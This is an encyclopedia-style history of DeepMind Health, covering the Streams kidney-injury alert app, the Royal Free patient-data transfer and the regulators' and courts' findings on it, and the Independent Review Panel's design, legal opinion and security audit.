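# DeepMind Health and its Independent Review Panel, 2016–2018

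## The unit, its leaders and the Streams app

DeepMind Health was the health division of DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence company that Google owns. It opened in February 2016 and worked with hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). In November 2018 the company announced that the unit's main team would move to Google, and the move was complete by September 2019. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that warns hospital staff when a blood test suggests sudden kidney damage. The unit is remembered at least as much for receiving the records of 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free hospital trust in London, which led regulators to get involved, and for the panel of unpaid outsiders that DeepMind appointed to scrutinise it in public.

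### Founding and launch

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and kept it as a separate legal entity within the group that is now Alphabet. Suleyman explained why DeepMind turned to health care in the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The founders had wanted to develop AI and then do some good with it, and they considered applying it to food distribution, nanomaterials, transport, drones and drug discovery. They chose health care because they thought they could contribute most there, above all in handling data. Suleyman also expected the resulting data to be "a crucial asset for research", so research was part of the appeal from early on, even though the first product was a tool for hospital wards.

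In July 2015 clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which became DeepMind's first hospital partner, approached the company. (An NHS trust is a public body that runs hospitals, in this case including the Royal Free Hospital and Barnet General Hospital.) The clinicians wanted to discuss AI software that would use the trust's patient data, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *NHS England's smartphone app for identifying acute kidney injury*, but the project ended up with something much simpler.

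DeepMind (2016) announced the health unit on 24 February 2016, and said it was starting in Britain because the NHS mattered so much to its staff. The unit had about 15 people, including two newly hired physicians, according to the Bloomberg report *Google's DeepMind Forms Health Unit to Build Medical Software* (2016). DeepMind was also buying Hark, a task-management app for clinicians from Imperial College London.

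### Who led what

Suleyman, co-founder and head of applied AI at DeepMind, was the executive in charge. The first data-sharing agreement with the Royal Free, dated 29 September 2015, lists a signatory with that title. The privacy group medConfidential (2016) noted that he signed it for Google UK Ltd.

Dominic King, a former clinical lecturer in surgery at Imperial and co-founder of Hark, joined DeepMind in early 2016 and was the unit's clinical lead. Some later biographies describe him as the head of the unit, but he held that role only in its later period. A University of Oxford seminar listing, *Dr Dominic King*, gives his title as Clinical Lead in December 2017, as does a profile by Doctorpreneurs (2018) from the following April. An undated CogX conference biography, *Dominic King*, gives the more senior title of Health Lead for DeepMind. In his own account, preserved in the Live Forever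 Club's *Dominic King*, he "went on to lead DeepMind Health" before the team joined Google Health in late 2019. It is unclear exactly when he became head, but by November 2018 he was senior enough to sign the announcement of the move, *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018), with Hassabis and Suleyman.

Will Cavendish joined DeepMind from the civil service, where he had worked on the MyNHS transparency website. Digital Health's *Google Deepmind recruits government health tech managers* reported his arrival and that of a former NHS IT programme director. Ben Laurie, a security engineer, was building a system to let the hospital audit every use of its data. Alan Karthikesalingam, a surgeon, led the machine-learning research. Chris Laing, a consultant nephrologist (kidney specialist), was the central figure on the hospital's side. He helped design Streams and oversaw its first two pilots.

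### How Streams worked

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function, often caused by infection, dehydration, surgery or drugs. It has few symptoms at first. Doctors detect it mainly by a fast rise in blood creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove.

The difficulty at the Royal Free lay more in how results were handled than in the test itself. *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) reported that, under the old routine, non-specialists usually read results in batches at the end of the day, hours after the laboratory had released them. They had no way of knowing when a result was ready, and had to page or telephone a kidney specialist if they wanted one.

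From March 2015, NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, required hospital laboratories to install the same algorithm for detecting AKI. Hospitals had built their own systems, and one might miss a patient whom another identified (NHS England, 2014). The requirement covered only detection. *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (Hill and Selby, 2014) treated alerting, meaning how the result reaches a clinician, as a separate step. It left the choice of alerting method largely to each hospital, and Streams provided one such method.

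The algorithm uses arithmetic to compare each new creatinine result with the median of the patient's results from 8 to 365 days ago, the lowest from the past 7 days, and the lowest from the past 48 hours. A result at least 1.5 times either of the first two, or more than 26 micromoles per litre (µmol/L) above the third, counts as possible AKI. *Maximising Acute Kidney Injury Alerts* (Sawhney, Marks and colleagues, 2015) sets out the adult thresholds below. The last column applies the ratios to a patient whose baseline is 80 µmol/L.

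| AKI stage | Rule | New result, if the baseline is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to under 2 times baseline, or a rise of more than 26 µmol/L within 48 hours | 120 to 159 |
| 2 | 2 to under 3 times baseline | 160 to 239 |
| 3 | At least 3 times baseline, or at least 1.5 times baseline with a result above 354 µmol/L | 240 or more |

Suppose a woman had three creatinine tests over the past year, at 76, 80 and 90 µmol/L, and none in the past week. Her baseline is the median, 80. She comes into hospital with an infection, and her creatinine is now 130. Dividing 130 by 80 gives 1.63, so the algorithm returns stage 1. If her creatinine were 170, the ratio would be 2.13 and the algorithm would return stage 2.

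A man with long-standing but stable kidney disease might have a creatinine of 160, his usual level, on Monday and 188 on Tuesday. The ratio is only 1.18, but the algorithm also returns stage 1 for him because his creatinine rose by 28 in a day. Hill and Selby warned about such cases because a swing of that size may be normal variation in these patients. Sawhney and colleagues checked the algorithm against a nephrologist's reading of case notes for 4,464 patients in Scotland. It flagged 90.5% of those with clear AKI but also 14.0% of those with only chronic disease, so a clinician has to look at every alert.

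With Streams, that clinician was a specialist who received alerts on an iPhone. The app applied the algorithm to a live feed of results and sent an alert with the AKI stage, a graph of past creatinine, warnings of dangerous complications such as high potassium, and the patient's medical history. Filters excluded children, and the hospital excluded dialysis and critical care patients. A kidney registrar (a doctor in specialist training) was on site day and night and usually responded first. A consultant received the same alerts, while critical care outreach nurses received only stages 2 and 3. In the example above, the woman's result of 130 would go only to the kidney doctors, and a result of 170 would also go to the nurses.

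The team used the app to decide which patients needed a visit. They were meant to review each case within two hours, or immediately if the patient's life was in danger. At the bedside they followed a standard care protocol, which included looking for the cause and stopping harmful drugs. They usually supported the patient's own doctors instead of taking over. Streams alerted them again if the stage worsened, or if the kidneys had not recovered after 48 hours. According to the Centre for Public Impact, on a typical day the app analysed 2,211 blood tests and issued 23 alerts, 11 of which needed immediate action.

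None of this used AI. The Next Web's *Google's first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016) quoted DeepMind's statement at the launch: "To date, no machine learning has been involved in these projects". The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) confirmed that this was still true in June 2018, though it expected Streams to include AI-driven alerts one day.

### Patient data and the law

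An app of this kind needs identifiable records, including past results to serve as a baseline. The algorithm uses results from at most the previous year, but the medical history shown on the screen can go back much further. The central dispute over Streams became how much of this history DeepMind needed and on what legal basis it could use it.

Under data protection law, the **data controller** decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal duties. The **data processor** handles the data on the controller's instructions. For Streams, the trust was meant to be the controller and DeepMind the processor. The **Information Commissioner (ICO)** enforces this law in the United Kingdom.

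Under the separate rules of medical confidentiality, staff may share records for **direct care**, the treatment of an individual patient, on the basis of **implied consent**. This means they don't ask the patient, because the patient would reasonably expect the sharing. A hospital doctor relies on implied consent when sending a blood sample to the laboratory. Research and product development are not direct care and need another basis, such as explicit consent or the removal of identifying details. The **National Data Guardian (NDG)**, at that time Dame Fiona Caldicott, advises the health system in England on such questions.

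### The machine-learning research

The unit did use AI in research projects separate from Streams. It worked with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on the automated reading of optical coherence tomography scans, which are cross-sectional pictures of the retina. The scans help diagnose common causes of blindness but take an expert a long time to interpret. The Moorfields records were historic and de-personalised, meaning that patients' identifying details had been removed.

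A second project, with University College London Hospitals (UCLH), concerned radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Before treatment, a specialist must outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that the beam spares healthy tissue. This takes about four hours per patient, and experts' outlines sometimes differ. DeepMind wanted to automate the outlining with software. In November 2017 it added a project on mammograms with the Cancer Research UK Imperial Centre, starting with de-personalised images from about 7,500 women.

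Karthikesalingam's group also worked on predicting AKI before it happens, but used medical records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to an RTS biography of him. Nobody at the Royal Free received alerts from such a model through Streams in these years.

### What Streams achieved

The Royal Free London (2016) announced a five-year partnership with DeepMind that November. It said Streams would help reduce the 10,000 deaths a year from preventable causes in UK hospitals and free more than half a million hours a year for direct care at the trust, which it equated with over 150 extra nurses. Half a million hours divided among 150 nurses is about 64 hours a week each, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. DeepMind (2017) reported the following February that some of the nurses estimated the app saved them up to two hours a day.

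Much of this was a forecast about a fuller app, with task management and alerts for other illnesses, that the partners meant to build over the five years, so it would be unfair to judge it by the kidney alerts alone. But the trust also made a prediction about the first version that can be checked: it expected "an immediate improvement in AKI-related patient safety and outcomes".

The evaluation was published in two peer-reviewed papers in July 2019. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) covered patients who already had AKI when they arrived as emergencies. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) covered those whose alerts came later in their stay. King, Suleyman and other DeepMind staff were co-authors on both. The 2017 protocol assigned the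 analysis to university researchers, and an independent committee reviewed it before publication.

Both papers compared the period before deployment (May 2016 to January 2017) with the period after it (May to September 2017). They used Barnet, which did not have Streams, as the comparison site, so that an improvement common to both hospitals would not be attributed to the app. The primary outcome was recovery of kidney function, defined as a return of creatinine to within 120% of baseline by discharge. The figures below are odds ratios for the step change at the Royal Free when Streams was introduced, with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

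| Outcome | Emergency arrivals | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery (primary) | 1.03 (0.56–1.87) | 1.00 (0.58–1.71) |
| Death within 30 days | 0.44 (0.19–1.01) | 1.18 (0.55–2.52) |
| Worsening AKI stage | 1.22 (0.30–4.89) | 1.96 (0.86–4.47) |
| Move to intensive care or kidney unit | 1.26 (0.57–2.79) | 1.50 (0.57–4.00) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1.59 (0.78–3.28) | 1.22 (0.65–2.29) |
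| Dialysis or similar at 30 days | 0.51 (0.10–2.50) | 0.04 (0.00–0.62) |

There was no effect on the primary outcome in either group. The one clear result in the table, on dialysis among inpatients, rests on so few cases that the paper describes the estimate as unreliable. Recovery among emergency patients showed a better trend over time at the Royal Free, but the trend did not differ significantly from that at Barnet, the comparison site. Cardiac arrests fell substantially across the Royal Free (odds ratio 0.55), but they also fell at Barnet, and the difference between the hospitals was not significant.

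The intervals are wide, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. It had fewer cases than planned, and the months with Streams included no winter, when AKI patients tend to do worse. Improvement was also hard to show at the Royal Free because deaths there were already relatively low. Before Streams, 15.0% of its emergency AKI patients died within 30 days, compared with 18.1% of AKI patients nationally.

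Care did get faster. A specialist looked at the typical alert within 11.5 minutes for emergency patients and 14 minutes for inpatients. In a sample of emergency cases, the share of AKI that staff missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3%, and the median time to deal with kidney-damaging drugs fell from 207.5 to 145 minutes. These before-and-after figures come from the Royal Free alone, without Barnet as a control, but the drop in missed cases is large and is what one would expect from sending alerts straight to a specialist.

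The inpatient paper also found that the cost of an admission fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free than at Barnet (95% confidence interval £222 to £4,024). This figure excludes the price of the technology, and the researchers could not say what caused the saving. They estimated that Streams would pay for itself if it cost less than about £1,600 per admission. Neither paper measured how much nursing time the app freed.

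## The Royal Free data transfer and the regulators' findings

### The 2015 agreement

Before DeepMind got involved, the Royal Free was already sending patient records through a secure feed to University College London, which was working on a system to detect acute kidney injury (AKI) earlier. When that project ended in 2015, the trust and the university asked DeepMind to build something similar. Much of this detail emerged years later, when a patient sued. The High Court judgment on his claim, *Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023), drew on statements by Cían Hughes, a doctor who played a central role in developing Streams and gave evidence for Google and DeepMind.

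The trust and Google UK made the first data-sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. The eight-page document described a platform called Patient Rescue, which would produce alerts for acute kidney injury and also help doctors detect, diagnose and treat illness "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), a detailed critique of the deal, pointed out that nothing in the agreement ruled out using AI on the records. However, the trust remained the data controller, DeepMind had to follow its instructions, and any research required anonymised data and ethics approval. DeepMind was to return or destroy all identifiable records when the project ended on 29 September 2017.

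The companies had wider plans. In October 2015 they applied for ethics approval to use machine learning to predict AKI and other kinds of deterioration, and got it two weeks later. In January 2016 DeepMind and the trust signed a non-binding memorandum on a five-year partnership. The memorandum became public that June through a freedom of information request. Possible projects included predicting deaths and readmissions, managing beds and reading heart traces during labour. According to the judgment, Google and DeepMind maintained that they never pursued the wider project and used the records only for Streams. The patients' lawyers had no evidence to the contrary, but noted that the companies had revealed little about when and why they dropped it.

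### What the trust sent

Accounts differ on when the transfer of records began. Hughes dated both the live feed and a one-off transfer of older records to October 2015. Powles and Hodson gave 18 November, and the ICO also dated DeepMind's processing from November.

The amount of data transferred is also uncertain. The agreement covered five years of past records, and Powles and Hodson describe a transfer reaching back to 2010. Hughes said the trust sent four years' worth at most, because much of the older data was unusable. Hughes also said it sent only one year of laboratory results from Chase Farm, one of its three hospitals. The figure of 1.6 million patients comes from the ICO. Google and DeepMind did not dispute it, though neither side in the court case could calculate the exact number.

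The trust's systems generated an electronic message each time something happened to a patient. DeepMind received the messages about admissions, transfers, discharges, and tests and their results, including blood tests and X-rays. A message could contain the patient's name, date of birth, address, sex and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's typed notes. Separate codes recorded past diagnoses and procedures. DeepMind therefore held records on people who had only come in with a broken bone, and on people who had never visited the hospital but whose GP had sent a blood sample to its laboratory. The trust did not tell any of them about this or give them a chance to opt out.

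The transfer was so large for practical reasons. Streams relied on past records, and nobody could know in advance which patients would develop AKI. A feed to the university already existed, and the trust found it easier to redirect it than to set up a new one. Hughes added that everyone expected Streams to go live much sooner than it did.

These reasons explain a broad feed better than they explain the transfer of years of past records. The AKI algorithm uses only the previous year's data, so anything older was useful only for display. By the trust's own figure, AKI affects about one in six inpatients, and the transfer also covered people who had long since left the hospital or died. Powles and Hodson suggested fetching past records only for patients who had just had the relevant blood test, and argued that the trust should have improved its systems if they could not do this. In 2016–17 the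 trust asked DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, which suggests it had decided that it had sent too much.

### The story comes out

When DeepMind announced Streams in February 2016, it did not mention how many records it held. *New Scientist* revealed the scale on 29 April. Google responded that it was using the data only for the kidney app. The trust supported this statement on 4 May and pointed out that patients could opt out. According to *Google DeepMind and the Royal Free* (2017), a letter from the privacy group medConfidential to the National Data Guardian, the group complained on 1 June 2016 about the copying of five years of hospital records. The ICO opened an investigation.

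When clinicians began testing Streams on real patients in December 2015, DeepMind had not registered it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices. According to Powles and Hodson, registration was required before live tests. DeepMind stopped using the app in July 2016 while it completed the registration, which the High Court judgment dates to about 30 August.

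On 10 November 2016 the trust and DeepMind replaced their first agreement, which had ten months left to run, with a new set. DeepMind published the new contract, which described the project and the rules for handling data in far more detail. The new contract did not resolve whether the transfer a year earlier had been lawful.

### Was testing an app direct care?

The trust relied on implied consent for direct care. It argued that Streams existed to treat patients, that any of the trust's patients might one day develop AKI, and that DeepMind was therefore helping to care for all of them. Testing was necessary because a hospital cannot responsibly use an alert system it has not tried on its own data. The official definition of direct care gave this argument some support because it includes assuring safe care through local audit, as Dame Fiona Caldicott had reminded the trust that August in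 a letter from the National Data Guardian (2016).

Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, rejected the trust's argument in a letter of 16 December 2016, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind*. Developing new technology is not direct care, she wrote, even if the finished product will provide it. She added that implied consent works only where the sharing fits what patients reasonably expect, and she did not think this sharing did. She addressed testing specifically in another letter in February 2017, which Sky News published in May. National Health Executive's *Patient data shared with Google on inappropriate legal basis, says NDG* quoted her reasoning that doctors could not yet rely on Streams, so any help it gave patients was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer".

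The design of the tests supports her view. Hughes said that DeepMind built the app with made-up data, and that clinicians then tried it on 200 to 300 of the kidney team's patients. They diagnosed AKI in the usual way and compared the result with what Streams produced. They based these patients' care on the usual diagnosis and used the comparison to check the software. The comparison might barely count as local audit for these patients, but it did not benefit the other 1.6 million, whose records were in the database during the tests.

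For those patients, the trust had to rely on the argument that they might need Streams later. Powles and Hodson objected that the same reasoning would let DeepMind hold the records of everyone in the NHS. Google replied that clinical systems normally hold a lot of data that nobody is using. That is a fair point about a live hospital system, which has to be ready for whoever comes in, but it is much weaker for an app that no doctor could yet use to treat anyone.

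Organisations can seek permission to use identifiable records without consent for purposes other than direct care. They apply under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 through the Confidentiality Advisory Group, an expert body, but the trust never did so.

### The ICO's ruling

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. She found breaches of four of the Act's eight principles. The ICO's announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), summarises the breaches.

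Principle 1 requires fair and lawful processing. The ICO did not accept that the testing was direct care, so the trust did not have patients' implied consent and had no defence for breaching its duty of confidentiality. It had also failed to tell patients properly how their data was being used.

Principle 3 requires data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, an ICO blog post published the same day, Denham wrote that the trust had not persuaded her that disclosing 1.6 million records to test the app was "necessary and proportionate".

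**Principle 6** requires organisations to process personal data in line with people's rights, which include a right to object in some circumstances. Patients who did not know about the transfer could not object to it.

**Principle 7** covers security and also requires a controller to have a written agreement that binds its processor to act only on the controller's instructions and to protect the data. The breach more likely concerned the agreement, because the 2015 one lacked detail and DeepMind said that nobody had raised any concern about how safely it kept the data.

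The ICO also criticised the trust for carrying out its privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data. Such an assessment reviews a project's risks and should come before the project starts. Powles and Hodson say the trust began its assessment on 8 October 2015, nine days after the agreement. They add that it did not consider the historical records or the patients who would never have the relevant blood test.

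The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking with four commitments:

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials;
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidentiality in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with steps to ensure transparency;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO, which could publish them.

The ICO imposed no fine and did not require the trust to stop using Streams. It could fine a controller up to £500,000, but only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its commentary *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), found it hard to see how this case could meet that test.

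The ICO ruled against the trust because the 1998 Act placed these duties on data controllers. It treated the trust as the controller and DeepMind as its processor, so it did not find DeepMind in breach. DeepMind did commit to the audit alongside the trust, according to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017).

DeepMind responded the same day. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and how people might feel about a big technology company working in health. They had built Streams for clinicians and had not thought that patients and the public should help shape it. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They also called it a mistake not to publicise the work in 2015, and conceded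 that the first agreement should have had more detail. They did not say that DeepMind had broken the law, and stressed that it had only ever been a processor.

### Was DeepMind only a processor?

Powles and Hodson had disputed this four months before the ruling. They argued that a company's legal role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it. DeepMind stored the records, restructured them and decided how to turn them into a product, using expertise that the trust lacked. In their view, this gave DeepMind enough say over why and how the records were processed to arguably make it a joint controller, with its own legal duties.

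They compared it to an example in the ICO's guidance, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company uses its own secret methods to decide what data to collect and how to analyse them. The ICO concludes that the tracking company is not a mere processor.

They also thought the 2015 agreement too weak to make DeepMind a data processor. It allowed tools for almost any illness and did not prohibit combining the records with other data Google held. Their complaint that nothing in writing bound DeepMind to act only on the trust's instructions looks overstated, since the agreement did provide for processing in line with those instructions.

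DeepMind and the trust maintained that their roles were those set out in their contract. Suleyman and King cited the undertaking as recognition that the trust had "stayed in control of all patient data" and that DeepMind had followed its instructions throughout. DeepMind staff and advisers argued in a published reply to the article that the ICO had reached a different conclusion from the critics. The critics answered that the ICO had simply accepted DeepMind's description of itself.

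The evidence is mixed on whether DeepMind acted only as a data processor. The trust could tell DeepMind to delete years of records, as a controller would. But the companies also applied for approval to study how machine learning could improve on the NHS algorithm, which looks like setting a purpose of their own. If they never used the records for that study, as they maintain, the application is mainly evidence of what they intended. Powles and Hodson's case is strongest on the design of the system, because the trust never showed much understanding of how DeepMind was processing the data.

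### The audit and the clinician's conscience

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters for the audit, which was completed on 17 May 2018, and published the report that summer. Linklaters found that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful and that neither the testing nor the operation of the app had breached the duty of confidentiality. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* lists three recommendations that affected the company. DeepMind should tell the trust if it thought an instruction broke data protection law, keep checking what staff with remote access were doing, and help end the 2016 memorandum, which no longer reflected its work.

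The trust's lawyers disagreed with both the ICO and the National Data Guardian about testing. They argued that a disclosure breaches confidentiality only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. On 9 August, Denham asked Caldicott for her opinion and noted that she knew of no guidance on how hospitals could introduce technology like Streams without breaching their duty of confidentiality (Denham, 2018, *Common law duty of confidentiality*).

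Caldicott replied on 21 August that the test should be what the patient reasonably expects. For example, a doctor might have a clear conscience about a patient's 2013 X-ray report ending up on DeepMind's servers, because the data were secure, hardly anyone looked at them and the aim was to save lives. The patient might still be astonished to learn that an AI company had the report.

Caldicott also gave legal reasons in her letter (National Data Guardian, 2018). Linklaters relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a 2000 case that concerned anonymised data and was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. Later courts had moved towards relying on the patient's reasonable expectations. She also rejected the audit's claim that a breach requires some further harm to the patient, and questioned whether it was proportionate to use so many records for a system that would help relatively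 few people. Caldicott acknowledged that she had no power to rule on the common law, but her reading of the cases is more persuasive and fits better with implied consent, which depends on what patients would expect.

A list released by the National Data Guardian (2019) shows that in February 2019 the two offices were still corresponding about the audit's treatment of confidentiality. The ICO closed the case that July. According to Caldicott's *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*, the ICO reported that the trust had done everything required of it and that no data protection concerns remained. In August, Caldicott published her exchange with Denham and repeated that implied consent had been the wrong legal basis. Closing the case did not change the 2017 findings.

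### Prismall v Google

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind under data protection law in September 2021 on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. He dropped the claim after the Supreme Court, in *Lloyd v Google*, rejected a similar mass claim over the tracking of iPhone users. In April 2022 he brought a new claim for misuse of private information.

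He complained that the companies had obtained the records under a contract that allowed wider uses, stored them before Streams was ready, and used them to develop the app and to build up their own capabilities for future profit. He sought damages only for patients' loss of control over their information. The claim did not cover the use of Streams to treat patients from February 2017.

Prismall's claim failed because he brought it on behalf of the whole group. In England, one person can do this only if everyone in the group has "the same interest", and both sides agreed that this meant each of the 1.6 million patients needed a realistic claim. The court could not assess each person's damages separately in such a case, so Prismall had to leave out anything that made some patients' claims stronger and rely on the weakest claim that any member of the group might have.

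ICLR's law report *Prismall v Google UK Ltd and another* (2023) summarises that hypothetical claim. The patient's record would contain very little health information, none of it sensitive. DeepMind would store it securely for up to a year, and nobody would look at it. The patient would not be upset and would already have made the same information public. Williams decided that such a person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or a loss that was more than trivial. The claim for everyone else therefore failed too, and she struck it out in May 2023.

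The Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 11 December 2024. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024), in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, accepted that patients will normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes, but held that this depends on the circumstances of each case. Google's lawyers had argued that some patients make their treatment public, citing newspaper interviews with a new mother treated with the help of Streams and with Prismall himself, who had discussed his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The judges called this argument "not an attractive one" from a company that had used patients' data for its own commercial purposes without their knowledge or consent.

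Neither court found that the transfer had been lawful. Williams rejected Google's argument that everything it did with the records was direct care, and held that "some, but by no means all" of it was. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide where the boundary lay, so no court has definitively answered the trust's original argument. Both sides accepted that individual patients might still sue and win if they were not out of time. English law normally allows six years for such a claim, so most would now be too late. Another group claim looks unlikely. *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), a bulletin from the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, concluded that the ruling had probably ended this kind of action over personal information.

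## The Independent Review Panel: design, findings and limits

### How the panel was built

DeepMind let the panel's nine members investigate whatever they liked, hire experts and publish their findings, but gave them no power to make the company act. Suleyman chose all nine. In a foreword to the panel's first annual report, he wrote that he had known none of them and had wanted people who could be angry and critical, "to yell at us". The members were more cautious, saying that none of them had worked with him before and many had not met him.

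The panel elected as its chair Julian Huppert, a former MP for Cambridge who ran the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College, Cambridge. Three members came from medicine: Sir John Tooke, a professor of medicine at University College London; Donal O'Donoghue, a professor of renal medicine at Manchester; and Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*. Elisabeth Buggins chaired the Eastern Academic Health Science Network, one of the regional bodies that spread new practice in the NHS. Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, had founded a charity concerned with human factors in medicine, the ways design and working conditions lead people into mistakes. Mike Bracken had run the Government Digital Service, Eileen Burbidge was a venture capitalist who chaired Tech City UK, and Matthew Taylor was chief executive of the Royal Society of Arts. None of the members specialised in data protection. Quartz reported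 that Jon Baines, chair of the National Association of Data Protection Officers, thought DeepMind should appoint a specialist in the field.

Accounts differ on when the panel began. DeepMind and the panel both dated it to the unit's launch in February 2016. The Science Media Centre, which arranges press briefings on science, said DeepMind asked people to join in June 2016, after the *New Scientist* story. Perhaps DeepMind announced the plan in February and made the appointments later. Huppert was acting as chair by 6 July, when he wrote to medConfidential on the panel's behalf.

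The members agreed to a simple pledge in place of a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers had needed persuading. DeepMind provided £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom the panel could hire without asking the company. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. The panel's only obligation was to publish an annual report.

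The reviewers worked unpaid, as a sign of independence, but some of them could not spare the time the job needed. The panel considered asking a foundation to pay them, or having DeepMind give to charity on their behalf, and settled on a fee from DeepMind that members could keep or pass on. DeepMind Health agreed in its formal response, *Independent Reviewers*, to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director. For nine people that comes to £55,413, more than the panel's original budget.

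The panel's second report, in June 2018, set out this fee and several other changes to the rules.

| Matter | First year | Rules reported in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Suleyman chose the members, who elected the chair | The chair and a DeepMind representative nominate new members; DeepMind's head of applied AI has the final say |
| Money | DeepMind set the budget; the panel decided how to spend it | DeepMind also pays each reviewer £6,157 a year |
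| Access | DeepMind granted it, including to unredacted contracts | No change |
| Publication | The panel, without DeepMind's approval | The panel, but DeepMind gets five working days' notice of anything outside the annual report |
| Remedies | DeepMind decided which recommendations to follow | No change |

The panel agreed to all of this. DeepMind could reasonably ask for five days' notice so that it had time to reply, and the notice gave it no veto, but a year earlier the members had stressed that they could speak to the press whenever they wished. They had also asked for staggered three-year terms, which DeepMind accepted in July 2017. The new rules gave reviewers one year, with a suggested maximum of three years that DeepMind could extend. As head of applied AI, Suleyman decided who could join the panel, even though he was the executive under scrutiny.

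Three new reviewers were to replace Bracken, Bromiley and Horton: David Lock QC, a barrister; Maxine Mackintosh of One HealthTech, a network for under-represented groups in health technology; and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices, a coalition of health charities. Lock's appointment gave the panel a lawyer. Huppert stepped down as chair under the panel's two-year limit.

### The legal opinion

The most important matter before the panel in its first year was DeepMind's use of the Royal Free's records. The panel hired Peter Wainman, a data law specialist at the firm Mills & Reeve, and asked him whether DeepMind was a data controller or a data processor, whether it had breached the Data Protection Act, whether it had breached confidence, and whether the redactions in its published contracts were appropriate. DeepMind showed him the unredacted documents and let him ask for more.

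Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor. He found no evidence that it had broken its contracts with the trust or breached confidence. The panel took this to mean that the trust was legally responsible for any problem with using patient data in testing, and said it would not comment further. The panel had no role in reviewing the trust and had not discussed the matter with it.

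This left open whether the transfer was lawful and whether it needed to include so many records. The reviewers knew regulators were worried. They had read the correspondence, and the Royal Free's *NDG Covering Letter 25.11.16* (2016) thanked Caldicott for engaging with the reviewers as well as the trust. They said they did not want to prejudice the ICO's investigation, which they had expected to end before they published. Holding back was reasonable in July 2017, since the ICO ruled only two days before their report came out.

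It does not explain why the panel said so little in its second report, a year later. That report noted that the ICO had also treated DeepMind as a processor, and said that the Linklaters audit, which found the trust's use of Streams lawful, agreed with the panel's own legal advice. But according to the panel's summary, that advice, from Wainman, concerned DeepMind's conduct, while the audit concerned the trust's. The ICO had also not accepted the audit's view of confidentiality. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds* quoted the ICO's deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, as reserving the regulator's position on that point.

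The panel also published only a summary of Wainman's opinion, although it included the security, clinical and ergonomics reports in its appendices. Readers could not see whether or how Wainman addressed Powles and Hodson's argument for treating DeepMind as a joint controller.

The panel criticised the first data-sharing agreement as unclear and reported Wainman's view that DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data. King went further in January 2018, telling MPs that the ICO's findings were directed at the Royal Free but that DeepMind would "take our share of blame for those failings" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018).

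### Security and use in hospitals

The panel's most concrete evidence was on security. It invited three companies to bid and chose First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks testing and went inside the data centre. They found 11 weaknesses: two in the iPhone app, eight in the web interface through which the app exchanges data with other systems, and one in the server set-up. They rated the server weakness medium and the other ten low.

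The medium-rated weakness concerned files that any user could alter. DeepMind Health replied that only someone logged in to the server could do this, and that it controlled those logins tightly, but it agreed to reduce the number of such files. One of the low-rated weaknesses was that the app kept an access token on the phone and did not ask for a fresh login each time. A skilled attacker might extract a user name from the token. The panel accepted that keeping the token might be a trade-off to help staff in a hurry.

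First Base looked only at systems that DeepMind controlled, so its results don't cover security at the Royal Free. In 2018 the panel wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the weaknesses and that another audit was unnecessary. This conclusion was premature, although the remaining problems were small. The company's reply, printed on the same page, listed some of the fixes as planned. DeepMind had limited repeated requests only for logins, and could not yet remove an outdated cipher because it was waiting for changes to open-source software.

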